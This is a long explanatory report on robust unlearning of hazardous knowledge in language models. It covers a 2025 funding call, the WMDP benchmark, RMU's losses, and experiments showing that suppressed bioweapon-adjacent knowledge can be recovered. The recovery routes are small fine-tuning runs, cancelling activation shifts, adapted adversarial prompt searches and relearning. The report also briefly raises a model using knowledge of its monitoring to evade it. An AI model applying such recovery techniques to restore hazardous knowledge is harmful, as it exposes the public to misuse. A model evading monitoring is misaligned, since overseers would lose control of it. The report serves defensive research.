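# Robust unlearning of hazardous capabilities: Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding area

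## What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. A language model that declines to discuss dangerous viruses may still hold everything it learned about them, and someone with the right access may be able to recover it. Robust unlearning aims to prevent that recovery. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy listed it among 21 areas of technical AI safety research that it wanted to fund. It judged that existing methods fell far short of its definition of success.

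Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the organization in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after the call closed.

### Weights, fine-tuning and white-box access

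A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights at each step to make its predictions slightly better. The same weights store everything the model learns, from chemistry to French grammar. Each fact depends on many weights that also contribute to unrelated facts, so removing one subject, such as virology, tends to damage others.

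Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. It costs very little compared with pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who wants to remove the refusals.

White-box access means having a model's weights and being free to inspect, change and retrain them. Someone with this access can read and alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and can fine-tune the model for as long as their money lasts. A customer of a chat service can only send questions and receive answers, and the company can filter both.

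Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model to do badly on one set of text, the forget set, while keeping its performance steady on another, the retain set. The forget set contains material the model should lose, such as virology papers. The retain set contains material such as general biology or ordinary prose. Researchers have to report results on both sets, because a model that loses its knowledge of virology is useless if it also loses the ability to write a paragraph.

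Unlearning began as a privacy technique, in response to laws that let people have companies delete their data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) described privacy and data removal as the main focus of earlier work. Safety poses a different kind of problem because a privacy request usually concerns identifiable records, while hazardous knowledge is a whole subject, spread across thousands of documents mostly written for harmless purposes.

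Researchers have used "unlearning" to mean both suppression and removal. Suppression means that the model stops giving hazardous knowledge in its answers, but the information is still in its weights. Open Philanthropy wanted removal, which means that the information is no longer in the weights, so no procedure can recover it from them.

### The call for proposals

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for computing, a single project of six months to two years, a new academic laboratory, or a research organization. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. It took applications until April 15, 2025, then left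 the form open until July 15 for people it had asked to revise and for late applicants, who faced a high bar. It called the request partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for such funding.

The 21 areas fell into five clusters. Robust unlearning was in the first, adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a system behave safely and another tries to break it. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favorite areas. It marked three areas with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for proposals on them, and it steered undecided applicants away from these. Robust unlearning had neither mark, and it was the only one of the five areas in its cluster without a star. So the funder wanted proposals on it, but less than on jailbreaks, control evaluations, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training.

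Open Philanthropy described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and denied that the list named the objectively most important directions. It also asked readers for feedback on the priorities when it posted the list on a forum for alignment researchers (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The lack of a star for unlearning is therefore weak evidence about its merits, and better evidence about what a small group of grantmakers felt ready to judge and keen to back in early 2025.

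Researchers could also propose work on unlearning under the starred area on applications of white-box techniques, which use knowledge of a model's internal workings. Complete unlearning was one of the practical goals listed for that area. Applicants had to compare their technique with the strongest alternatives, including those that don't use the model's internals. Open Philanthropy warned that it expected many of the area's goals to be beyond current interpretability methods, the tools researchers use to work out what a network is computing.

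### The text on robust unlearning

The detailed description of the area is less than a page long in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to research areas that accompanied the call for technical AI safety (TAIS) proposals. The description begins by suggesting that removing some of a model's knowledge might make the model safer.

If language models could increase the number of people capable of building a bioweapon, a developer might use unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of virology. A developer might also remove what a model knows about how AI companies monitor it, in case the model would use that knowledge to evade the monitoring.

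Open Philanthropy justified spending the $40 million mostly by the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it. The biological motivation for unlearning is about human misuse, in which an AI does what its user asks, such as helping with dangerous virology. This difference may partly explain why the area had no star, though Open Philanthropy did not explain its stars area by area.

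Open Philanthropy wrote that existing unlearning methods "utterly fail" to remove the information from the model, citing studies by Łucki and colleagues, Lynch and colleagues, and Deeb and Roger. This wording is strong for a funding call and somewhat broader than the evidence, since the same text names several methods that neither Łucki and colleagues nor Deeb and Roger had evaluated. The evidence supported only the claim that the methods tested so far had failed.

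The area has one eligibility criterion and, unlike most other areas, lists no optional preferences. A project must evaluate its unlearning method by whether it can remove information so thoroughly that an adversary with white-box access to the weights, but without the unlearned information, cannot recover it. The funder recommended Deeb and Roger's procedure for this evaluation. A red team, which plays the attacker, receives the weights and some of the removed facts, then tries by any means to restore the model's performance on other removed facts that the team has not seen.

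The criterion required applicants to test unlearning methods against a strong attacker, but not to promise that a method would pass, which would have been bold given the funder's own verdict.

The three example projects have the same emphasis:

- Take published methods that had not yet faced this kind of evaluation, among them those of Georgiev, Tamirisa, Christ and Guo with their respective colleagues, and find out whether they pass.
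- Apply unlearning to facts that never appeared in the training documents and that the model instead inferred.
- Develop a method based on interpretability that scores well on Deeb and Roger's test.

Only the last of these is a request for a new method. The first is an audit of other people's work, and the second extends the problem to a harder kind of fact. The list is cautious for an area whose stated aim was better techniques, but sensible if researchers had been evaluating their own methods too leniently.

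### Why the definition is strict

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its definition of unlearning was narrower than some people's, and gave two reasons for it.

The definition separates unlearning from safety training. Suppose a developer trains one model to answer every virology question with a polite refusal or a wrong guess, and builds another that was never trained on any virology. Both may score the same on a hundred virology questions. Question-and-answer tests cannot tell them apart, and by that standard ordinary refusal training would count as unlearning. The difference should appear after someone fine-tunes both models on a few virology facts, because the first model still has other virology facts in its weights that can be recovered and the second has none.

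Refusal training is useful, but the strict definition of unlearning excluded it. Researchers with a better method of suppression could instead apply under the neighboring area on alternatives to adversarial training, which did have a star. That area asked for ways to stop a model from ever breaking its developer's rules, and one of its example projects was a model that never helps a user make a bomb.

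The other reason was that the funder thought unlearning should address model theft. A company that offers a model over the internet can screen questions for signs of weapons work, screen answers before sending them, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns and close them. These safeguards all run on the company's own machines, so they don't protect a stolen copy of the weights. Refusal training is in the weights, so the copy still has it, but the thief can fine-tune the copy on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Suppressed knowledge then becomes available again, and the only remaining protection is for the weights not to contain that knowledge.

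Anyone who legally downloads an openly released model is in the same position as the thief. Open Philanthropy mentions only theft, but its argument also applies to open models, where the problem is in some ways worse. The developer cannot recall the file, attackers can work on it for years, and any attacker who succeeds can publish the restored version for everyone else.

The definition is more lenient than it first appears because it assumes that the adversary does not have the unlearned information. Without this condition, an attacker could train the model on the complete forget set and then quiz it on the same material, which would show that the model can learn, but not whether the knowledge had remained in its weights. But real attackers seldom lack the information entirely. Someone trying to build a weapon can get textbooks and published papers, and could fine-tune a stolen model on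 them. Restoring a lost ability by training on the forgotten material, or on something close to it, is called relearning. A model could fully meet Open Philanthropy's criterion, with no trace of virology in its weights, and still relearn the subject from a large body of text.

Whether that matters depends on the threat. Removal works if the danger is that the model gives an attacker information they could not have found elsewhere. But if the danger is that the model brings together scattered public knowledge and patiently teaches it, the attacker can still collect the material, and the useful measure becomes how much time, data and computing the relearning takes. Open Philanthropy's criterion sets no standard for this.

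### The grants, and the funder's priorities since

Two awards came from this area. According to the public notice of the first, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended $584,108 over two years to develop robust unlearning techniques under professors Virginia Smith and Steven Wu. The notice links the May 2025 award to the call. The amount is about 1.5% of the $40 million Open Philanthropy had expected to spend.

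OptimAI Lab (2025), an academic research group, announced the other grant, which funds two years of work on theory and algorithms under the title "Invariance in LLM Unlearning", but did not publish the amount. Invariance presumably means that the forgetting should hold when somebody later changes the model, which is close to what Open Philanthropy asked for. The lab names its collaborators only as Sijia and Shiyu. The first is very likely Sijia Liu of Michigan State University, whose work on unlearning also has other funders. Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025) lists $268,000 from the National Science Foundation for a four-year project that Liu leads. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science Trustworthy AI Grant* describes another project led by Liu, funded by Schmidt Sciences, on removing sensitive knowledge from a model's written reasoning as well as its final answers.

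The call as a whole grew well past its first budget. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it helped to more than triple the organization's giving to technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The letter explains that early in 2025 the safety team had concluded that the field now had useful research paradigms but was short of money and talent. Robust unlearning only partly fits that diagnosis, because it had a test that researchers could work toward but, by the funder's own account, no method that worked.

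Coefficient Giving has since moved toward much larger bets. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which dates from after August 2026, reported that the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion in the year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It wants to start new organizations through Project Tailwind, a call for founders, and expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones, to focus on its most important bets. The update does not mention unlearning.

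Concern about biological risks does not seem to have kept attention on unlearning either. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. But the plan against engineered pandemics that its chief executive singled out in the 2025 letter consists of protective equipment, safer buildings, detection systems and rapid medical countermeasures, which are defenses for when someone has already obtained the hazardous knowledge.

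## Suppressing hazardous knowledge: WMDP, RMU and the tests that followed

Open Philanthropy criticized existing unlearning methods for only suppressing knowledge, which leaves it in the weights. The best-known example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from 2024. Its inventors released it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), now one of the most widely used tests of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge.

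### What WMDP measures

AI companies and governments kept their tests for dangerous capabilities private, so outside researchers had no common way to measure their own methods. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to provide a public test, but a list of questions about building a weapon, with the correct answers marked, would help someone build it.

They therefore asked about knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know along the way. Some questions cover precursors, such as published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before designing a new one. Others cover neighboring topics or single components of a weapon. They hoped that a method that removes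 this surrounding knowledge would also remove much of the most dangerous knowledge.

The benchmark has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. Experts also flagged sensitive questions for exclusion, two more experts screened each biology and chemistry question, and the team had the benchmark assessed against US export controls.

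The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive ones. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the proxy works, though it comes from a single model.

A low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that it could guide someone through the steps. Li and colleagues also warned that many biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model might answer from memory without understanding.

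In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions harmless, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. A method that removed only the dangerous knowledge would have left the model in that experiment with a score of about 30%. A cybersecurity score of exactly 25%, which is what random guessing would produce, may therefore mean that a method has removed too much.

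### How RMU works

A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and passes them through layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations that later layers cannot use, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before.

The developer picks one fairly early layer, ℓ, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. They also draw a random direction, u, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout. Training then repeats three steps.

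1. The model reads hazardous text. The forget loss measures how far its activations at layer ℓ are from a target, c·u, where the number c sets the target's size:

   L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

2. The model and its frozen copy both read ordinary text. The retain loss measures how far apart their activations are at the same layer:

   L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

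3. The developer adds the two, with a weight α on the second, and adjusts the model to reduce the total:

   L = L_forget + α·L_retain

If the forget loss reached zero, every token of hazardous text would have the same large, meaningless activation. The weight α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, determines how strongly the training protects everything else.

RMU changes weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. For Zephyr-7B, ℓ was the seventh layer.

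The first release of the benchmark came with a more elaborate method, CUT, which pushed activations toward the direction they would take if the model were a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction did not matter and that the method worked by making the activations larger, so Li and colleagues replaced the novice direction with a random one. The resulting method, RMU, uses noise to keep hazardous facts from reaching the model's answer, rather than locating and erasing them.

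The forget set consisted of biology papers, including those behind the WMDP questions, and passages about offensive hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not include the questions themselves. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team also assembled retain sets of general biology and ordinary programming, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because training on similar text restored some of the unlearned material. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

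### Scores and side effects

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the last two columns show scores on two of those subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
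| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Earlier methods did much worse. Li and colleagues tried three on Zephyr-7B, and the most effective on biology lowered accuracy only to 43.8% while also reducing the MMLU score by seven points.

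But RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology, which the benchmark's designers wanted to keep. Two of the three models did no better than guessing on virology questions afterwards. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this because virology is one of its 57 subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on college biology fell by only five points, so the damage was concentrated in subjects close to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

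*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) measured this side effect more directly, using safe questions close to the WMDP topics. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 questions on biology and 100 on cybersecurity. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 98% to 47%, while its MMLU score fell by about one point. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions. The starting score of 98% from such a small model suggests that the biology questions were fairly easy, which makes the drop more worrying because the model lost basic material.

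Li and colleagues proposed that companies could handle such losses by serving the unlearned model to the public and giving vetted users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original.

### The evidence that RMU was robust

A low WMDP score shows only how a model answers one kind of question. Shortly before WMDP appeared, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that a single measure can be misleading. They examined a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter by training it to avoid the books' vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich's measure scored how well the model completed passages about the books, so it tested whether the model avoided that same vocabulary. By this measure, the model's familiarity with the books had fallen by 77%. But Lynch and colleagues found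 that it answered Harry Potter trivia questions about as well as the original model, and short-answer questions slightly better. It had also become less familiar with English mythology.

Li and colleagues therefore tried to recover the knowledge in other ways. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. At every layer of the RMU models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG test covered only two prompts, too few to measure how well RMU resists such attacks in general.

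However, when the team fine-tuned an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They had suspected this might happen because RMU changes only three layers, and wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Li and colleagues did not count this as a failure, because they had designed RMU for a closed model that customers reach through an application programming interface (API). A company that lets customers fine-tune the model can apply RMU afterward, before serving the result. Li and colleagues stated that RMU does not reduce the risk from models with public weights.

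So RMU fell short of Open Philanthropy's white-box standard by its inventors' own account. Their experiment did not establish whether the fine-tuning had uncovered surviving knowledge or taught the model the subject again.

### Recovery from ten unrelated examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set that did not contain the answers to the WMDP questions. RMU had lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning raised it to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss, and barely changed the model's MMLU score.

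The biology retain set consists of general papers. Li and colleagues excluded everything in the forget set and screened the rest for keywords from the hazardous topics. Fine-tuning on ten texts from this set cannot teach a model the answers to several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens. The answers must already have been in the model's weights, and the fine-tuning only restored access to them.

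RMU's design probably explains why so little training was enough. It trains three layers to produce noise when the input is hazardous text and leaves the later layers intact, so a small adjustment that weakens the noise lets the rest of the network work as before.

In another experiment, Łucki and colleagues recovered the answers without any training. They identified the directions in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations and cancelled those shifts while the model was running. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. They found the directions by comparing the model with its original version, which a thief might not have, but they also developed a variant that does not need it. In either case, a few directions could not have supplied the missing answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

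These results also explain why the earlier robustness tests were so reassuring. The probes read the activations, which RMU had filled with noise, while the knowledge was in the weights. Łucki and colleagues got a similarly low score, 31.8%, with another technique that reads answers from activations. The same noise had disrupted the GCG search. After the researchers adapted the search to RMU, it found text that raised the model's score to 53.9%.

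### Comparison with refusal training

Łucki and colleagues also tested whether unlearning was better than the ordinary safety training it was supposed to improve on. They trained Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common technique that trains a model to favor one of two answers, in this case a refusal over the correct answer. They also tested negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that uses only the answers a model should avoid.

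| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After ten retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After cancelling the shifts in activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| MMLU, before any recovery | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in both experiments. Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as safety training does, and questioned whether they offer any practical advantage. Their doubt goes slightly too far for RMU, which lowered the MMLU score by one point, compared with eight for their refusal training.

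NPO held up best and suppressed the hazardous knowledge more deeply than RMU, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. It also lowered general ability by six points. NPO still had not removed the knowledge, since fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored it in all three models.

They acknowledged that their test was stricter than the one RMU was built to pass, and argued that white-box attacks matter more as open models become more powerful. The scores may also overstate how useful a recovered model would be to an attacker. Some of the text that the adapted search found led the RMU model to choose the right options, but the model still could not hold a conversation. Other text let it converse fluently, but it was often confidently wrong.

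### Tests behind an API, and relearning in 2026

It is fairer to judge RMU in its intended setting, where the evidence is mixed. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that changing the prompt could restore some of the lost ability, though Łucki and colleagues describe the recovery as moderate.

Diamant and colleagues ran a broader set of attacks that left the weights unchanged, and recorded the highest score that any of them achieved. On Zephyr-7B, the attacks raised RMU's biology score only from 32% to 36%, but raised NPO's from 25% to 52%. On Llama-3-8B, they raised RMU's score from 25% to 28%. However, RMU had also cut that model's MMLU score from 60% to 40%, so some of the apparent robustness may be general damage to the model.

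The fine-tuning results rule out robust erasure for RMU on Zephyr-7B, although Diamant and colleagues took such low scores as a sign of it. Their attacks included the adapted search that Łucki and colleagues had used to reach 53.9% on an RMU version of the same model. A different RMU training run or a less thorough search could explain the gap between 36% and 53.9%. Until someone explains it, 36% is better treated as a minimum for what prompting can recover.

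Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, returned to attackers who have the weights. They applied 11 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned each resulting model on 50 documents from the forget set, and compared WMDP scores before and after. The original model scored 69.8% on biology. Five methods had lowered the model's scores without wrecking it:

| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After relearning |
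|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 26.9 | 68.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 50.2 | 69.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 |

The methods that looked best before relearning regained the most, partly because all five ended near the original score and those that started lowest had the furthest to climb. The ranking before relearning, which is what a standard benchmark reports, therefore did not show how much knowledge an attacker could recover. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) likewise found that none of the well-known methods tested could prevent relearning on WMDP biology material.

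A few models in the TRIAGE experiment did seem to resist relearning. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the hazardous text badly, the biology score was 24.7% both before and after relearning. But gradient ascent had also cut accuracy on general subjects from 66% to 27%, which left the model of little use. Resistance to relearning therefore means little unless researchers also report what the model can still do.

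Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method had changed the model internally, by tracking which weights most affected its predictions on the forget set. Models with larger changes tended to regain more of the knowledge, so a developer cannot take a large change as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

RMU had almost no effect on the largest model they tried, Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.5% on biology before unlearning and 83.0% after. The cause may be tuning rather than the model's size. They list a single value of c for RMU, 6.5. Li and colleagues had used that value for Zephyr-7B but 300 for the much larger Yi-34B.

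The 50 documents came from the forget set, so training on them could have taught the model new information as well as restored access to knowledge it still had. Restored access is the more likely explanation for the nearly complete recovery, because 50 documents are too few to cover most of the benchmark's questions, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Deeb and Roger's test, which Open Philanthropy recommended, is meant to separate the two.

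## Removing information from the weights: the test the funder chose

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a strict definition of removal and a test designed to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. None of the three methods they tested removed much of what a model had learned in pretraining.

### A definition of removal

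Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, and a developer applies an unlearning method to that fact. Now suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training documents gave that year. If the method removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of any training run. Nobody could then tell from the weights which year was correct, however much skill and computing power they had.

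Deeb and Roger express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Mutual information is the uncertainty about Y before anyone sees the weights, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

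I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ))

If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely at the outset, H(Y) is one bit, and weights that determine the year carry one bit of information about it. A model that refuses to give the year may still have that whole bit in its weights.

The definition applies only to questions whose answers nobody could guess from general knowledge. For example, general knowledge is enough to rule out that the WHO is a million years old, but not to tell whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

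Researchers can't observe what the weights would have been if the other answer had been correct, so they have to estimate the mutual information by attacking the model. If an attacker can extract the right answer to 90% of such two-way questions, the weights must contain at least half a bit per question on average. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better attack might succeed.

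### Retraining without the data

An older standard compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard" and explains why it can fail. A developer can delete documents from a training set, but the model still learns patterns from those that remain. One of the paper's examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw the character because he appeared in people's personal photographs.

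Bogen and colleagues use "removal" to mean leaving data out of training, and a model can meet that older standard while failing Deeb and Roger's. Suppose a developer drops every document that gives the WHO's founding year but keeps one that mentions its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The retrained model meets the older standard, but its weights still contain information about the year. The reverse can also happen. A model that produces gibberish whenever the WHO comes up behaves unlike any retrained model, but its weights might contain nothing about the year.

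The developer therefore has to decide how much to leave out. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman by deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form, but this would also delete much that nobody wanted to lose.

### Facts that a model can infer

Choosing a forget set is hardest when no document states the fact to be removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper on inference from scattered training data, researchers fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. A developer trying to remove such a fact would have no sentence stating it to include in the forget set. Open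 Philanthropy proposed this problem as a project in its call.

The closest work is on "deep unlearning", which aims to stop a model from deducing a forgotten fact from others it retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that forgets that Camila Flores is Wyatt Ross's mother. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts both can deduce that Camila is Wyatt's mother.

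Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They then tested four unlearning methods on four models, trying to remove a single fact each time. The methods either left the fact deducible or made the model forget more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on the larger models.

Outside family trees, the clues are often weaker. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that a model might infer someone's position in a company from mentions of them attending board meetings or signing executive decisions. Any clue that makes one answer more likely keeps the mutual information above zero, so a developer would have to deal with every such clue to remove the information completely.

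*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the supporting facts first. Its method, DUMIC, questions the model about a target fact, collects chains of other facts that imply it, and picks a minimal set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it has found. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because they have the same parents, so the developer would also unlearn one child's link to each parent.

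They tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts. With a version of NPO on the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model, unlearning only the target facts scored 0.39 out of 1 for breaking the chains. Unlearning every supporting fact they had found raised the score to almost 1, but the model then gave its original answer to only 20% of questions about neighboring facts. Unlearning DUMIC's smaller selection scored 0.58, and the model kept its original answer to 84% of those questions.

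That is a better compromise, though far from complete. The method also became less effective with more targets. On another model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a subject like virology contains far more than 200 facts. The scores come from multiple-choice answers, so they cannot show whether the supporting facts were removed from the weights or the model merely stopped giving them.

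### How the test works

Deeb and Roger call their test Retraining on T (RTT). It has four steps.

1. Collect independent facts that the model knows, so that learning some of them gives no help in guessing the others. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Learning from T that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. If the model then answers the question about the king correctly more often than chance, the answer must already have been in its weights. The method works because unlearning gives the model a general tendency to withhold both sets of facts, and training on T reverses that tendency.

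Earlier researchers had counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn the forgotten material. Nobody could tell how many steps would indicate that the material had been removed, and training on too many of the forgotten facts risked teaching the model the answers. Because the facts in RTT are independent, the attacker can train on hundreds of them without teaching the model the rest.

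Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and used four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions with little overlap | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
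| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for invented names | Fine-tuning | MMLU subjects |

In each case T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for RTT and the final measurement, since an unlearning method should affect a fact whatever format it appears in.

They tested RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Random incorrect answer trains it on sentences that present wrong options as true. For the main results, they let each method reduce accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They tried six learning rates for RTT and reported the attacker's best result, averaged over two choices of V.

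### What RTT recovered

Deeb and Roger summarize each result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

A recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge an attacker has recovered, because even a model that knows nothing will guess some answers correctly. Suppose the original model scores 65% and chance is 25%. Complete removal would give a recovery rate of 38%, since 25 ÷ 65 = 0.38. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is 32 points above chance. The original model scored 40 points above chance, so the attacker would have recovered about 80% of the knowledge.

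Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and RTT still restored much of the forgotten material. RMU's protection of the model's other abilities therefore does not fully explain why the information survived. They also ran RTT on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

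RTT raised the accuracy of a model that had never seen the birthdays to at most 31.2%, which supports the test. This is slightly above chance, probably because the researchers reported the best of many runs on a small set of questions.

For the opposite check, they built a model that they knew still contained the facts but hid them. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to withhold some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and RTT quickly brought it back to 83%. This was a hard case for RTT because the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than stop answering all questions about birthdays.

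### The birthdays that did not come back

The main experiment on Random Birthdays had a different outcome. RTT recovered most of the birthdays after unlearning with RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with either gradient difference or random incorrect answer. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to the score of a model that had never learned them.

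Deeb and Roger had first reported the opposite. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information after unlearning. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found and corrected the error, and when they reran the experiment, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

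They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes facts learned this way easier to erase than facts from pretraining. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only one such dataset. But the result matters because researchers often test unlearning on invented facts, which a model can only have learned from extra training. TOFU, the benchmark that inspired Random Birthdays, uses fictitious biographies, and Wu and colleagues used a fictitious family. A method that succeeds on such facts may still fail on virology that a model learned from thousands of documents in pretraining.

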